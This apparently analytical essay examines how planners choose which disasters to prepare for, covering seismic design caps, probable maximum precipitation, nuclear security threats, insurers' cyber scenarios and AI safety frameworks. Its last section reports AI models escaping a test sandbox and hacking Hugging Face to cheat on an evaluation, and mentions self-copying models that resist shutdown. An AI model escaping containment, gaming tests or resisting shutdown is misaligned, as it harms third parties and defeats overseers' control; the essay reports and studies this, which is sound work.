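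The American building code shows why the dispute matters. In 1997 its drafters raised the return period for the design shaking from about 475 years to 2,475, then multiplied the resulting shaking by two-thirds. This would have required much stronger buildings in parts of California, so they capped the shaking near major faults at a deterministic value. They argued that designing for more would be impractical and too expensive, a reason that doesn't depend on how likely stronger shaking is.

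The cap still changes how often shaking exceeds the design level. In Bradley's example, a fault that ruptures every 500 years accounts for 30% of the hazard at a site, so the 2,475-year shaking is at the 94th percentile of what that fault produces. If a cap lowers the design to the 84th percentile, shaking from the fault will exceed the design level 2.6 times as often. If the fault ruptured only every 5,000 years, the 2,475-year shaking would be below the median and the cap would make no difference. The people who lose protection therefore live near the most active faults.

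The 2022 American standard keeps the cap but uses a probabilistic model to decide which faults count. New Zealand, which adopted a cap in 2004, left it out of its 2024 draft. Bradley supports leaving it out, partly because studies have repeatedly found that designing for stronger shaking adds little to construction costs.

### The most rain that can fall

Dam engineers seemed to have a firmer limit in probable maximum precipitation, the supposed physical maximum rainfall for a place. To estimate it, they start with a catalogue of extreme storms and decide which could have happened over the dam's catchment. They then increase the rainfall to allow for wetter air. If a storm dropped 500 mm of rain when the air above held 50 mm of water, and the air there could hold 70 mm, they multiply by 70/50 and get 700 mm. In mountains they also adjust for the terrain.

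In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours. That figure comes from a mason jar, because the area had no proper rain gauges. According to the National Academies, the estimated maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States depends heavily on where engineers think that storm could have occurred. Nobody can tell which other storms are missing from the catalogue because nobody measured them. The Academies also found no solid scientific basis for adjusting recorded rainfall for moisture, though they thought the adjustment plausible as a safety factor.

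In 2024 the National Academies proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with a very low probability of being exceeded in any year, partly because of doubt that precipitation has an upper limit. Climate change has also already altered extreme rainfall, so the new definition applies to "a specified climate period" and estimates can change with the climate. In addition, the old method gave engineers no way to calculate how uncertain an estimate was.

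The new definition requires someone to choose the probability. The country has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of meeting a storm beyond its design, there would be about 1.6 such storms a year. The Academies estimate that this would mean roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there would be one such storm about every 600 years. The rough probabilities for existing estimates cover this whole range, so two dams built for the "maximum" rain could differ by a factor of 1,000 in how often that rain is exceeded, a difference the old definition concealed. The Academies left the choice of figure to federal and state agencies, asking them to work out what society would accept.

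The Academies want scientists to estimate rainfall from extremely rare storms by running detailed climate models many times, since rainfall records cover only roughly 10 to 100 years. Modellers would need to simulate 100,000 years to expect even ten storms beyond the 1-in-10,000-year depth. The Academies think useful estimates are possible within a decade. Meanwhile, they recommend improving the present method with radar data and adjustments for a warmer climate.

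The Academies can only recommend a definition, and the agencies have to adopt it. The first follow-up was a consultation session at a conference in Denver that September, where committee members and scientists from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, joined state dam officials (McCormick, 2024, *National PMP Updating*).

The National Academies note that floods larger than the design flood have still very rarely destroyed dams and plants built to the old standard. Engineers can choose a very safe severity for a mistaken reason, but they cannot tell from this safety record whether the design storm is a true maximum or one that comes once in a million years.

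### Limits that hold

Some physical limits are secure enough that planners can rely on them without judging probabilities. A nuclear power station of the usual kind cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3–5% of the uranium in its fuel is the type a bomb needs, and a nuclear explosion is physically impossible at that concentration. Designers can therefore leave such an explosion out of their scenarios. When a dam bursts in dry weather, the flood cannot contain more water than the reservoir held, so a town downstream can plan for that volume however likely the dam is to fail.

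Two of the limits depend on things people can measure, the make-up of the fuel and the volume of the reservoir. The limit on rain, by contrast, came from a short list of storms and an assumption about wetter air. The limit on reactor accidents depended on how a building would behave in a meltdown that nobody had seen.

Geologists also used to assume a maximum size for earthquakes, because they thought that a fault broke in fixed segments, which limited the magnitude. But the Kaikōura earthquake of 2016 broke many segments at once. New Zealand's 2004 standard assumed a magnitude of 8.1 on the Alpine Fault, whereas the 2022 national model includes ruptures nearly three times as long, with magnitudes of up to 8.55. Even if the magnitude were known, the shaking would have no clear maximum. Bradley finds no sound basis for cutting off predictions at less than three standard deviations above the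 median. At Otira, three standard deviations above the median is about 3.2 g, more than two and a half times the usual design value.

Even a well-established physical limit may be too strict to use. A reactor cannot release more radioactivity than its core contains, so a regulator could require every site to be safe if all of it escaped, but few sites would be isolated enough. If the regulator instead plans for a tenth of it to escape, it needs a reason other than the physical limit for choosing that fraction.

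## Scenarios about attackers: terrorism, cyberattack and security threats

Preparing for one attack changes the chance of others, because terrorists and hackers can look at the defences and attack somewhere else. By contrast, strengthening a building near a fault doesn't change how often the fault ruptures.

The record is also short. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, points out that computers have been common only since the 1980s. It adds that most cyberattacks on industrial equipment over the previous 20 years never became public.

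### One attacker and two targets

A hypothetical city has a port and a stadium, and each year there is a 2% chance that a terrorist group tries to attack one of them. A successful attack would do $1 billion of damage at the port or $800 million at the stadium. Without guards, either attack has a 50% chance of success. The group knows how well each place is defended and picks the one where it expects to do more damage. The city's guards can cut the chance of success by a total of 40 percentage points, all at one place or divided between the two.

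| Guards | Expected damage if the group attacks the port | Expected damage if it attacks the stadium | Target | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $400 million | Port | $10 million |
| All at the port | $100 million | $400 million | Stadium | $8 million |
| Divided (23 points at the port, 17 at the stadium) | $267 million | $267 million | Either | $5.3 million |

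Planners who assume that the group will always attack the port expect guards there to cut the average loss from $10 million to $2 million. But the group switches to the stadium, so the loss falls only to $8 million. If the guards cost $4 million a year, they save less than they cost, although the planners expected them to save more. The guards are worth their cost if they are divided between the port and the stadium.

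A decision about the port raises the chance of an attack on the stadium from zero to 2%. Planners can treat the probability of a storm, $P(X)$, as fixed while they decide what to do about it. For an attack they need $P(X \mid d)$, where $d$ is the defences, and their choice of scenario partly determines $d$.

Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Before the city hired guards, every attack would have been on the port, and someone counting them would have concluded the stadium was safe. If the port then has no attacks for 20 years, that may be because the guards work or because nobody wanted to attack it.

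The example partly supports people who want to plan without probabilities. The best way to divide the guards is the same whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 10% a year. If the city divides them that way, the group has no reason to prefer either target, so the city can calculate its average loss without knowing which one the group will choose. But the city still needs the 2% to decide whether the guards are worth paying for, and a view of what the group wants. A group that cared more about publicity than damage might attack the stadium however well the city guarded it.

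The loss also depends on whether the group knows where the guards are. If the city could hide the guards, the group would keep choosing the port, and putting all the guards there would cut the average loss to $2 million after all.

### Could, would and can't afford

Someone who decides how strong an attack to prepare for may be judging what an attacker could do, what an attacker is likely to try, or what the defender can afford. A city can leave out an attack by submarine if the group it is worried about has no way of getting one. It might leave out an attack on the zoo if it thinks the group could attack there but probably doesn't want to. It might also leave out simultaneous attacks on two targets because it can't pay for enough guards.

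In each case a scenario disappears from the list, and an outsider who sees only the list can't tell why. As with the flood fund earlier, it helps to ask whether the planners would put the scenario back if they learned that the attack was much more likely than they had thought.

### The design basis threat

American nuclear power plants must prepare for an attack of a specified strength, called the design basis threat. It describes the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The plant's private guards don't have to defeat these attackers, but they do have to stop them from disabling equipment that prevents a release of radiation. The details are secret, because they could help someone planning an attack. (Nobody has to hide a flood scenario from the river.)

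The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the first version in the late 1970s. It added vehicle bombs after two events in 1993, the attack on the World Trade Center and an incident in which an intruder drove a vehicle into a nuclear site. In April 2003, after September 11, it increased the number of attackers and expanded the list of weapons. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC made these choices. The threat was always meant to be an attack that plants must resist "to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety", not the largest attack possible.

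The NRC's threat analysts had very little intelligence about nuclear plants in particular, and most terrorist attacks had happened abroad, so they had to decide which of those attacks were relevant. They first excluded weapons that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining weapon, they asked which groups had used it, how often, and how easy it was to get. They also asked whether it had appeared in stable countries or only in civil wars, and whether the targets were as well guarded as a nuclear plant. These questions are mostly about likelihood. Terrorists could use a weapon that rebels often use in a civil war, but they may be unlikely to use it against an American nuclear plant.

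The analysts chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to be discovered before it could strike. They also reasoned that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily all attack the same plant. Terrorists had just shown that they could organise several teams at once, so this was a judgment about how they were likely to use those teams.

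In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, arguing that a bomb that large was improbable, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some sites had too little land for the necessary barriers. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used larger bombs and that including one would not be reasonable or practical.

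The industry also objected to several weapons. It estimated that defending against one of them would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, and then up to $2 million a year. The analysts removed some of these weapons, again because terrorists had rarely used them, but kept one that terrorists had used extensively since the 1970s. The NRC's commissioners, who make the final decision, voted to remove that weapon and one other that the analysts had recommended including.

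The commissioners gave different reasons. One thought the two weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", and a 1967 rule exempts plants from defending against such enemies. (The NRC told GAO that the rule was written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.) Another agreed that the weapons had become more likely to be used, but wanted staff to find out whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face them. A third wanted to keep both weapons, one of them because he thought plants could afford to defend against it.

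The table sorts the main reasons that people gave for a milder threat.

| Reason | What it concerns | Would it weaken if such attacks became more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger group would be easier to discover | What attackers are likely to achieve | Yes |
| Terrorists have rarely used this weapon or so large a bomb | What attackers are likely to try | Yes |
| Some sites have too little land | What the defender can do | No |
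| The defence costs millions of dollars per site | What the defender can afford | Only if the real objection is poor value |
| Fighting a foreign enemy is the government's job | Who should defend the plant | No |

The analysts had concluded that terrorists could plausibly use the two weapons the commissioners removed, and none of these reasons is that attackers lacked the ability. The NRC set the threat well below the limit of what attackers could do, based partly on likelihood and partly on what it thought private guards should have to face.

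A break-even probability shows how far the cost objection might depend on a judgment about likelihood. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage (an invented figure), and a defence against one weapon always works and costs $2 million a year at each site. The defence pays for itself if the chance of a successful attack with that weapon is above 1 in 50,000 per site per year. Across the country's 65 sites, that is about one attack every 770 years. Someone who calls the defence poor value must think such attacks are rarer than that, unless they expect attackers to switch weapons. If half of the attackers would succeed with a different weapon, the break-even frequency doubles to about one attack every 385 years.

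Someone can say that the government should deal with the weapon without judging how likely it is to be used. But this only changes who is responsible. People living near the plant face the same danger unless the government prepares for it. The NRC gave air attacks as an example of a threat that was mainly the government's responsibility, and said it was working with the aviation authorities on it.

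GAO found the process generally logical but criticised how the NRC combined these judgments. The same analysts assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments, which made it look as if the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the estimate of what terrorists might do. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, and that they would separate the two tasks in future. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle. Officials said detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

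The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, used intelligence similar to the NRC's but included weapons that the NRC left out, even for sites where the main danger was also a release of radiation. If the intelligence alone had determined which weapons to include, the two lists should have been much closer. The department set a still stronger threat for sites that store nuclear weapons, because the theft or detonation of one would be far worse. It can therefore take seriously an attack on a weapons site that it would ignore elsewhere, even if the two attacks are equally unlikely.

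GAO also called on the two agencies to plan for the same threat at sites holding material that could be used in a weapon. According to World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites*, the NRC disagreed because it and the department oversee different types of facility.

The choice also limits what the NRC learns from its tests. In its mock attacks on plants, the attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant that passes has shown only that it can resist an attack within those limits. The NRC later approved harder exercises, but only for plants that volunteer and have clearly succeeded in the standard ones.

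### What insurers assume

Insurers at Lloyd's work in groups called syndicates, which must estimate their losses in a fixed set of disaster scenarios. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 that every syndicate must report on. Nine are storms, earthquakes and floods, and the other two are terrorism and cyber risks. Each syndicate must also invent two scenarios for dangers that the others don't cover.

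Lloyd's also limits the estimated loss in most of these scenarios. For a syndicate with its own risk model, the loss before reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy) may not exceed 80% of its capital and forecast profit combined. After reinsurance, the limit is 30%. Both limits are the same for a terrorist attack as for a Florida hurricane, even if one is ten times as likely as the other, so likelihood matters only through the choice of scenarios, as in the American capital formula for banks.

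Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, have handled terrorism in a similar way. AM Best, which specialises in insurers, has asked American companies how much they would lose if a bomb of a fixed size went off where they insure the most property and workers close together. An insurer can find that place in its own records without knowing which buildings terrorists prefer. It can't work out from those records how big the bomb should be, so the agency has to judge that from what terrorists could build or have tended to use.

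Cyber scenarios also need updating as attackers change their methods. The *EMWG* committee page of the LMA, the association that represents Lloyd's insurers, reports that Lloyd's was revising its cyber scenarios and expected draft returns in April 2026.

### How "Business Blackout" reached 1 in 200

In the *Business Blackout* scenario, hackers damage 50 power generators in the north-eastern United States and leave 93 million people without electricity, some for weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion. In the worst of three variants, the hackers damage 100 generators and the cost exceeds $1 trillion.

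Lloyd's calls the scenario "improbable", but also says it is within the 1-in-200-year benchmark for insurers. In its announcement, Lloyd's (2015) said that such events were thought to be "well within" the benchmark. These descriptions are compatible, because an event with a 1% chance each year is improbable but still twice as likely as a 1-in-200-year event.

But the figure of 1 in 200 did not come from an estimate of how often hackers attack power grids. The researchers designed the three variants to match roughly the loss of power capacity that they would expect from accidents or bad weather once in 50, 100 and 200 years. They explain the method in Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015). They took 1,102 American power cuts from 2002 to 2014, estimated how much electricity each one left undelivered, and extended the pattern to much larger cuts. This gave losses of 45, 89 and 178 terawatt-hours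 for the three return periods. (The two regions in the scenario use about 950 terawatt-hours a year.)

The variants are much smaller than that. On the researchers' curve, the loss is almost exactly proportional to the return period, so it is easy to place each variant on it.

| Variant | Electricity not delivered | Insurers' losses | Intended return period | Return period on the researchers' curve |
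|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.5 TWh | $21.4 billion | 50 years | about 20 years |
| Longer | 39.5 TWh | $40.0 billion | 100 years | about 45 years |
| Extreme | 67.7 TWh | $71.1 billion | 200 years | about 75 years |

So even the extreme variant is "well within" 1 in 200 on this curve. But the curve is doubtful. It uses 13 years of data to estimate what happens once in 200 years. The data also include two thunderstorms in July 2012 that supposedly cut off 320 and 330 gigawatts in one region, when peak demand in both of the scenario's regions together was only 194 gigawatts. The largest cuts influence an estimate like this most, so such errors probably make huge blackouts look more common than they are. For comparison, the researchers put the loss in the north-eastern part of the August 2003 blackout at 1.8 terawatt-hours, a tenth of the loss in the mildest variant.

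Even a perfect curve would not give the probability of the attack, because it shows how often blackouts that long occur from any cause. If weather and accidents alone cause a blackout this large once in 75 years, its annual chance is at least 1.3%, whether the chance of a successful cyberattack is 1 in 200 or 1 in a million.

The cause of a blackout affects who claims on insurance. In the mildest variant, insurers pay about $2.3 billion on behalf of companies that the power firms sue, such as suppliers of control systems and security software. A storm that cut off the same amount of electricity would hardly lead to those claims. Some policies also exclude cyberattacks but cover storms. An insurer therefore can't apply the return period of a blackout to the $21.4 billion.

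The researchers considered attackers separately, but without numbers. They thought criminal gangs would find easier ways to make money, political activists lacked the organisation, and a lone employee couldn't do enough damage. Terrorists had usually preferred attacks that killed many people. Some governments' hackers had the skill and resources but would fear American retaliation. Two of these judgments are about attackers' abilities, and the others are about their motives. Together they suggest a low probability, but they are too imprecise to show whether it is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000.

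The judgments about ability also look more like physical limits than they are. The researchers thought the attack would take a skilled team many months and cost millions of dollars. That makes it hard but still possible, and the difficulty can change as tools, including AI tools, improve. A group that couldn't carry out an attack last year may also now be able to hire someone who can.

The researchers made other choices to show insurers which of their policies might have to pay out, not because of likelihood or ability. They assumed that nobody identified the attackers and that the government did not declare the attack an act of terrorism, since such a declaration could have made taxpayers share the bill.

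### Probabilities for attacks that have never happened

Lloyd's has since worked with the same Cambridge centre on a series of scenarios for worldwide disasters, this time publishing probabilities. Lloyd's *Illuminating cyber crime* describes an attack on the systems that banks use to make payments, at three severities labelled 1 in 30 years, 1 in 200 years and 1 in 1,000 years. Lloyd's lists the "historical reference" for all three as "None – yet to occur".

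The labels must come from judgment, a model or both, because they can't be frequencies in past records. They are easier to challenge than the word "improbable", because someone who thinks the mildest attack is a 1-in-300-year event can see how far that estimate is from the label. But readers also need to know what period a probability covers. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports a chance of roughly 3.3%, or 1 in 30 years, but Lloyd's glossary for the series defines probability as the chance that the scenario occurs in the next five years. A five-year chance of 3.3% implies a return period of about 150 years, while a 30-year return period implies a five-year chance of about 16%.

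The headline loss of $3.5 trillion also depends on probabilities. An estimate of what would be lost if an event happened normally needs no probability for the event, but Lloyd's calculates such figures by averaging the losses at the three severities, weighted by their probabilities. If the weights match the labels, the mildest attack gets about 85% of the weight. Someone who thought the worst version relatively more likely would get a larger headline figure from the same three losses.

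For the series' space weather scenario, *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* (Delaney, 2025) reports losses of $1.2 trillion in the mildest case and $9.1 trillion in the most extreme. The published average of $2.4 trillion is well below the midpoint of more than $5 trillion because the mild case is weighted much more heavily. The expected loss is $17 billion, which implies a probability of about 0.7%. That is about once in 140 years if the probability is annual, or once in 700 years if it covers five years.

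Unlike solar activity, cyberattacks depend on politics. Lloyd's says that war slightly lowers the chance of small cyberattacks, because governments divert their resources to the fighting. Russian cyberattacks on other countries, for example, declined after the invasion of Ukraine. But a huge and indiscriminate attack may become more likely if a major power starts losing quickly. To estimate the probability of such an attack, an insurer would have to judge who will go to war and who will lose.

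## Likelihood judgments in AI risk exercises

AI developers have to decide which attacks their models might help someone carry out, and which harms a model might do without anyone intending them. The largest companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model develops them. The companies also have to choose scenarios for these frameworks, and they make judgments about likelihood at several points.

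### A causal pathway

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but in September it was still classifying its models by the framework's thresholds.

OpenAI puts an area of AI capability on its main list if the danger meets five criteria. The first is that the danger is "plausible", which OpenAI defines as having an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. This definition requires a known mechanism but no estimate of how often anyone will follow the pathway. The other criteria are that testers can measure the capability, that the harm would be severe enough, that nobody could have done the same with the tools of 2021, and that the damage would be immediate or beyond repair.

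OpenAI credits Meta's framework with inspiring some of this. Meta's early 2025 version also requires a causal pathway, and the company must be able to describe a threat scenario that it can simulate.

An analyst could apply these criteria without estimating a probability, but OpenAI makes likelihood judgments before and after applying them. It first decides whether a capability presents a "real risk" of severe harm. Once a danger is on the list, OpenAI evaluates how likely severe harm is when people use the model with its safeguards in place, which helps it decide what to do about the danger. Its thresholds are also partly based on frequency. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in making known weapons, which OpenAI associates with a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks.

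The "Critical" level, above "High", is for capabilities that open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". By definition, nobody can estimate how likely these harms are by counting past cases.

### "Foreseeable and material"

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the EU, is more open about probability. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also considers probability when deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. But its risk tiers describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities, so an outsider can't check the estimates.

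The state law *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a disaster. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee gives the threshold as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" has a numerical threshold. A risk is foreseeable, roughly, if a sensible person in the developer's position would anticipate it. This is close to "not ruled out by what is known", but it also depends partly on likelihood. "Material" means large enough to matter. In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. If Californian courts read the word similarly, a developer will have to judge likelihood to know what the law covers.

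The EU's AI Act explicitly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, they write risk scenarios and then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words (such as "unlikely") or in numbers.

None of these documents claims to avoid likelihood judgments. They mostly satisfy the weakest version of the neutrality claim, since they publish no probabilities.

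The severity thresholds also affect which risks count. One of OpenAI's two documents sets its threshold at $1 billion, and the other at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, raising the threshold from $1 billion to $200 billion excludes 199 of every 200 events that met the lower one. OpenAI explains the higher threshold as a way of giving the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. This reason is about priorities, and it would still apply if smaller disasters turned out to be more common than anyone thought.

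### Missing from the list

Someone who reads only the list of tracked dangers might suppose that OpenAI considered everything else remote. In several cases it gave other reasons.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, and its worst case was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The 2025 version dropped persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion", and finds it unconvincing. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the decision reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon.

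The researcher's reasons don't depend on mass manipulation being unlikely. If anything, it is one of the easier harms to imagine. "Harmful manipulation" does appear in OpenAI's other framework, which follows the categories in the EU's Code. OpenAI says there that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The same danger is therefore on one list and missing from the other, possibly without anyone having changed their mind about how likely it is.

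OpenAI also keeps a second list, of dangers that need more research. It includes models that copy themselves and resist being shut down, because the company thinks the threat models for this are not yet mature enough. It also includes nuclear weapons. OpenAI points out that a bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary information is classified, so the company can't fully study the problem itself. The need for fissile material is a reason to think that help from a chatbot would rarely be enough, while the secrecy limits what OpenAI can find out regardless of how likely the danger is.

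### Two kinds of exercise

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of 2025, describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, chose the story, drawing partly on tabletop exercises in which players acted as governments and companies, and presented it as its best guess. The group wrote two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down.

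Calling a scenario a best guess is a fairly bold likelihood judgment, and readers can easily mistake what it implies. AI 2027 treated 2027 as roughly the most likely year for the decisive steps, while some of its authors thought those steps would probably come later. Both can be true. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the next eight years has 10%, then 2027 is the most likely single year, but there is still an 80% chance that the steps come later.

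The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a very different exercise in which an AI model attacks a realistic simulation of a company's computer network. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that two leading models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, consistently took over the whole network. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

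This result is conditional, like a bank's loss in a given recession. The exercise leaves out the chance that anyone will try and what a real company's staff might do when they notice something odd.

Still, the institute had to decide what a "realistic" network looks like. Every model would look dangerous on a network with no passwords and harmless on one with perfect defences. A designer who wants something in between has to consider which defences are common. This is also a judgment about frequency, though about networks rather than attacks.

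Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests, avoids some of this by using real software, so nobody has to invent the defences, although someone still has to choose the products. Epoch AI quotes Irregular's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

### Short records that go out of date

The Federal Reserve can look back over 60 years of recessions, but only four were severe, so the true frequency of severe recessions is very uncertain. The record for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) is far shorter. Suppose a firm has let agents run its systems for three years without a long outage. From that record, it can rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate of more than about one long outage a year.

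A firm with a three-year record could pool it with those of 1,000 similar firms. If none had a long outage in about 3,000 combined years of operation, the rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 per firm per year. This works only if the firms' outages are independent. If all of them use the same two or three models, a single fault could stop hundreds of firms on the same day, and the pooled data would still cover only three years of exposure to that kind of event.

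Capabilities also change faster than anyone can collect data. Suppose a committee correctly puts the chance of some AI accident at 0.25% a year and calls it "remote". The rate then doubles every six months as models improve and firms give them more access. After two years it is 4% a year, 16 times the original estimate, and "remote" is no longer accurate.

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company now believed Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

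"Cannot rule out" is the least demanding meaning of "plausible", but it was enough for OpenAI to take precautions. OpenAI describes this as a deliberate policy, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't. A stress tester who sets a flood aside as remote judges that its probability is below some low level. OpenAI admitted that it could not make that judgment about its models crossing the threshold. The policy is workable because it covers only a short list of thresholds that OpenAI had already chosen.

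### How good have the forecasts been?

The plausibility of an AI scenario set a few years ahead depends on how fast the technology will improve, and there are enough past predictions about this to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18.

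Todd included his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Yet his projection of existing trends to the end of 2026 underestimated progress.

The record for 2025 alone looks better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasters and found that the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also close on most of the other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

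Committees that choose AI scenarios should probably treat this as a reason to distrust the claim that "models can't do that yet", especially in cybersecurity. It is weaker evidence about disasters. A forecaster can underestimate how well a model will score on a hacking test and still overestimate how often models will bring down a power grid, because a disaster also requires an opportunity and often someone who wants it to happen. The forecasting errors also aren't independent. If general progress was faster than people expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and hacking would all have been too low.

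### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test. Epoch AI reports that this took at least three previously unknown security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

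TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". An unprecedented event can still be plausible, and the company's own framework suggests that this one was. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that models able to get past its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which it runs them) and its monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. It had identified a causal pathway, so by its own definition an escape was plausible 15 months before one happened.

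The capability should not have surprised anyone either. Epoch AI argues that several independent tests had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws and combine them to break into realistic systems, though the details of the incident would have been hard to predict. The article had the benefit of hindsight, since it appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure, but the tests it cites were older than the breach. The UK's AI Security Institute had also seen a smaller version of the incident, in which a model given a challenge that was impossible by mistake tried to get into the system running the test.

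Most of these tests measured what a model could do if someone told it to attack. They showed little about how often a model would attack a stranger's computers just to raise its score. Planners who assess terrorist threats have to judge both ability and intent. The same applies to AI models, but people had much better evidence about the models' ability than about their intent.

OpenAI seems to have misjudged the danger when it decided what to monitor. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Ranking workloads by risk is partly a likelihood judgment, although this ranking included no scenario or probability. The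 model that escaped was not being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The release schedule may also have contributed to the gap in monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. According to the summary, two employees told executives months before the incident that they were worried about how the company monitored new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Both explanations can be true, since a manager who thinks an escape is unlikely will be less willing to delay a release to prevent one.

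OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Lawmakers also had to decide which incidents to plan for. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, cites it as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires developers to report incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a structured test, so the bill would apparently not require anyone to report another like it. The draft was dated three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, and its wording alone doesn't show why the drafters exempted tests. They may have assumed that whatever happens in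 a test stays contained, which would be a likelihood judgment, or they may have known that testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and not wanted a report every time they succeeded.

### When a surprise counts against a label

Suppose that at the start of 2026 one analyst had given a breach like this a 1% chance within the year, and another had given it 20%. After the breach, someone who had trusted them equally should think the second analyst is 20 times as likely as the first to have had the better estimate. So a surprise is evidence against a low estimate, and sometimes strong evidence, but it isn't proof, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen.

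The number of other events the first analyst had called unlikely also matters. A committee that sets aside 100 unrelated events, each with a true chance of 1% a year, should expect about one of them to happen each year. The chance of at least one is 63%. Newspapers will report the event that happened, but not the 99 that didn't. Five or more in one year would be a reason to question the committee's judgments, since the chance of that is only about 1 in 290 if each event's true chance is 1%.

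The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic count for less than two independent surprises, because both companies were testing models with similar abilities, in similar ways, at about the same time. Underestimating how well the latest models could hack could have led an analyst to miss both.

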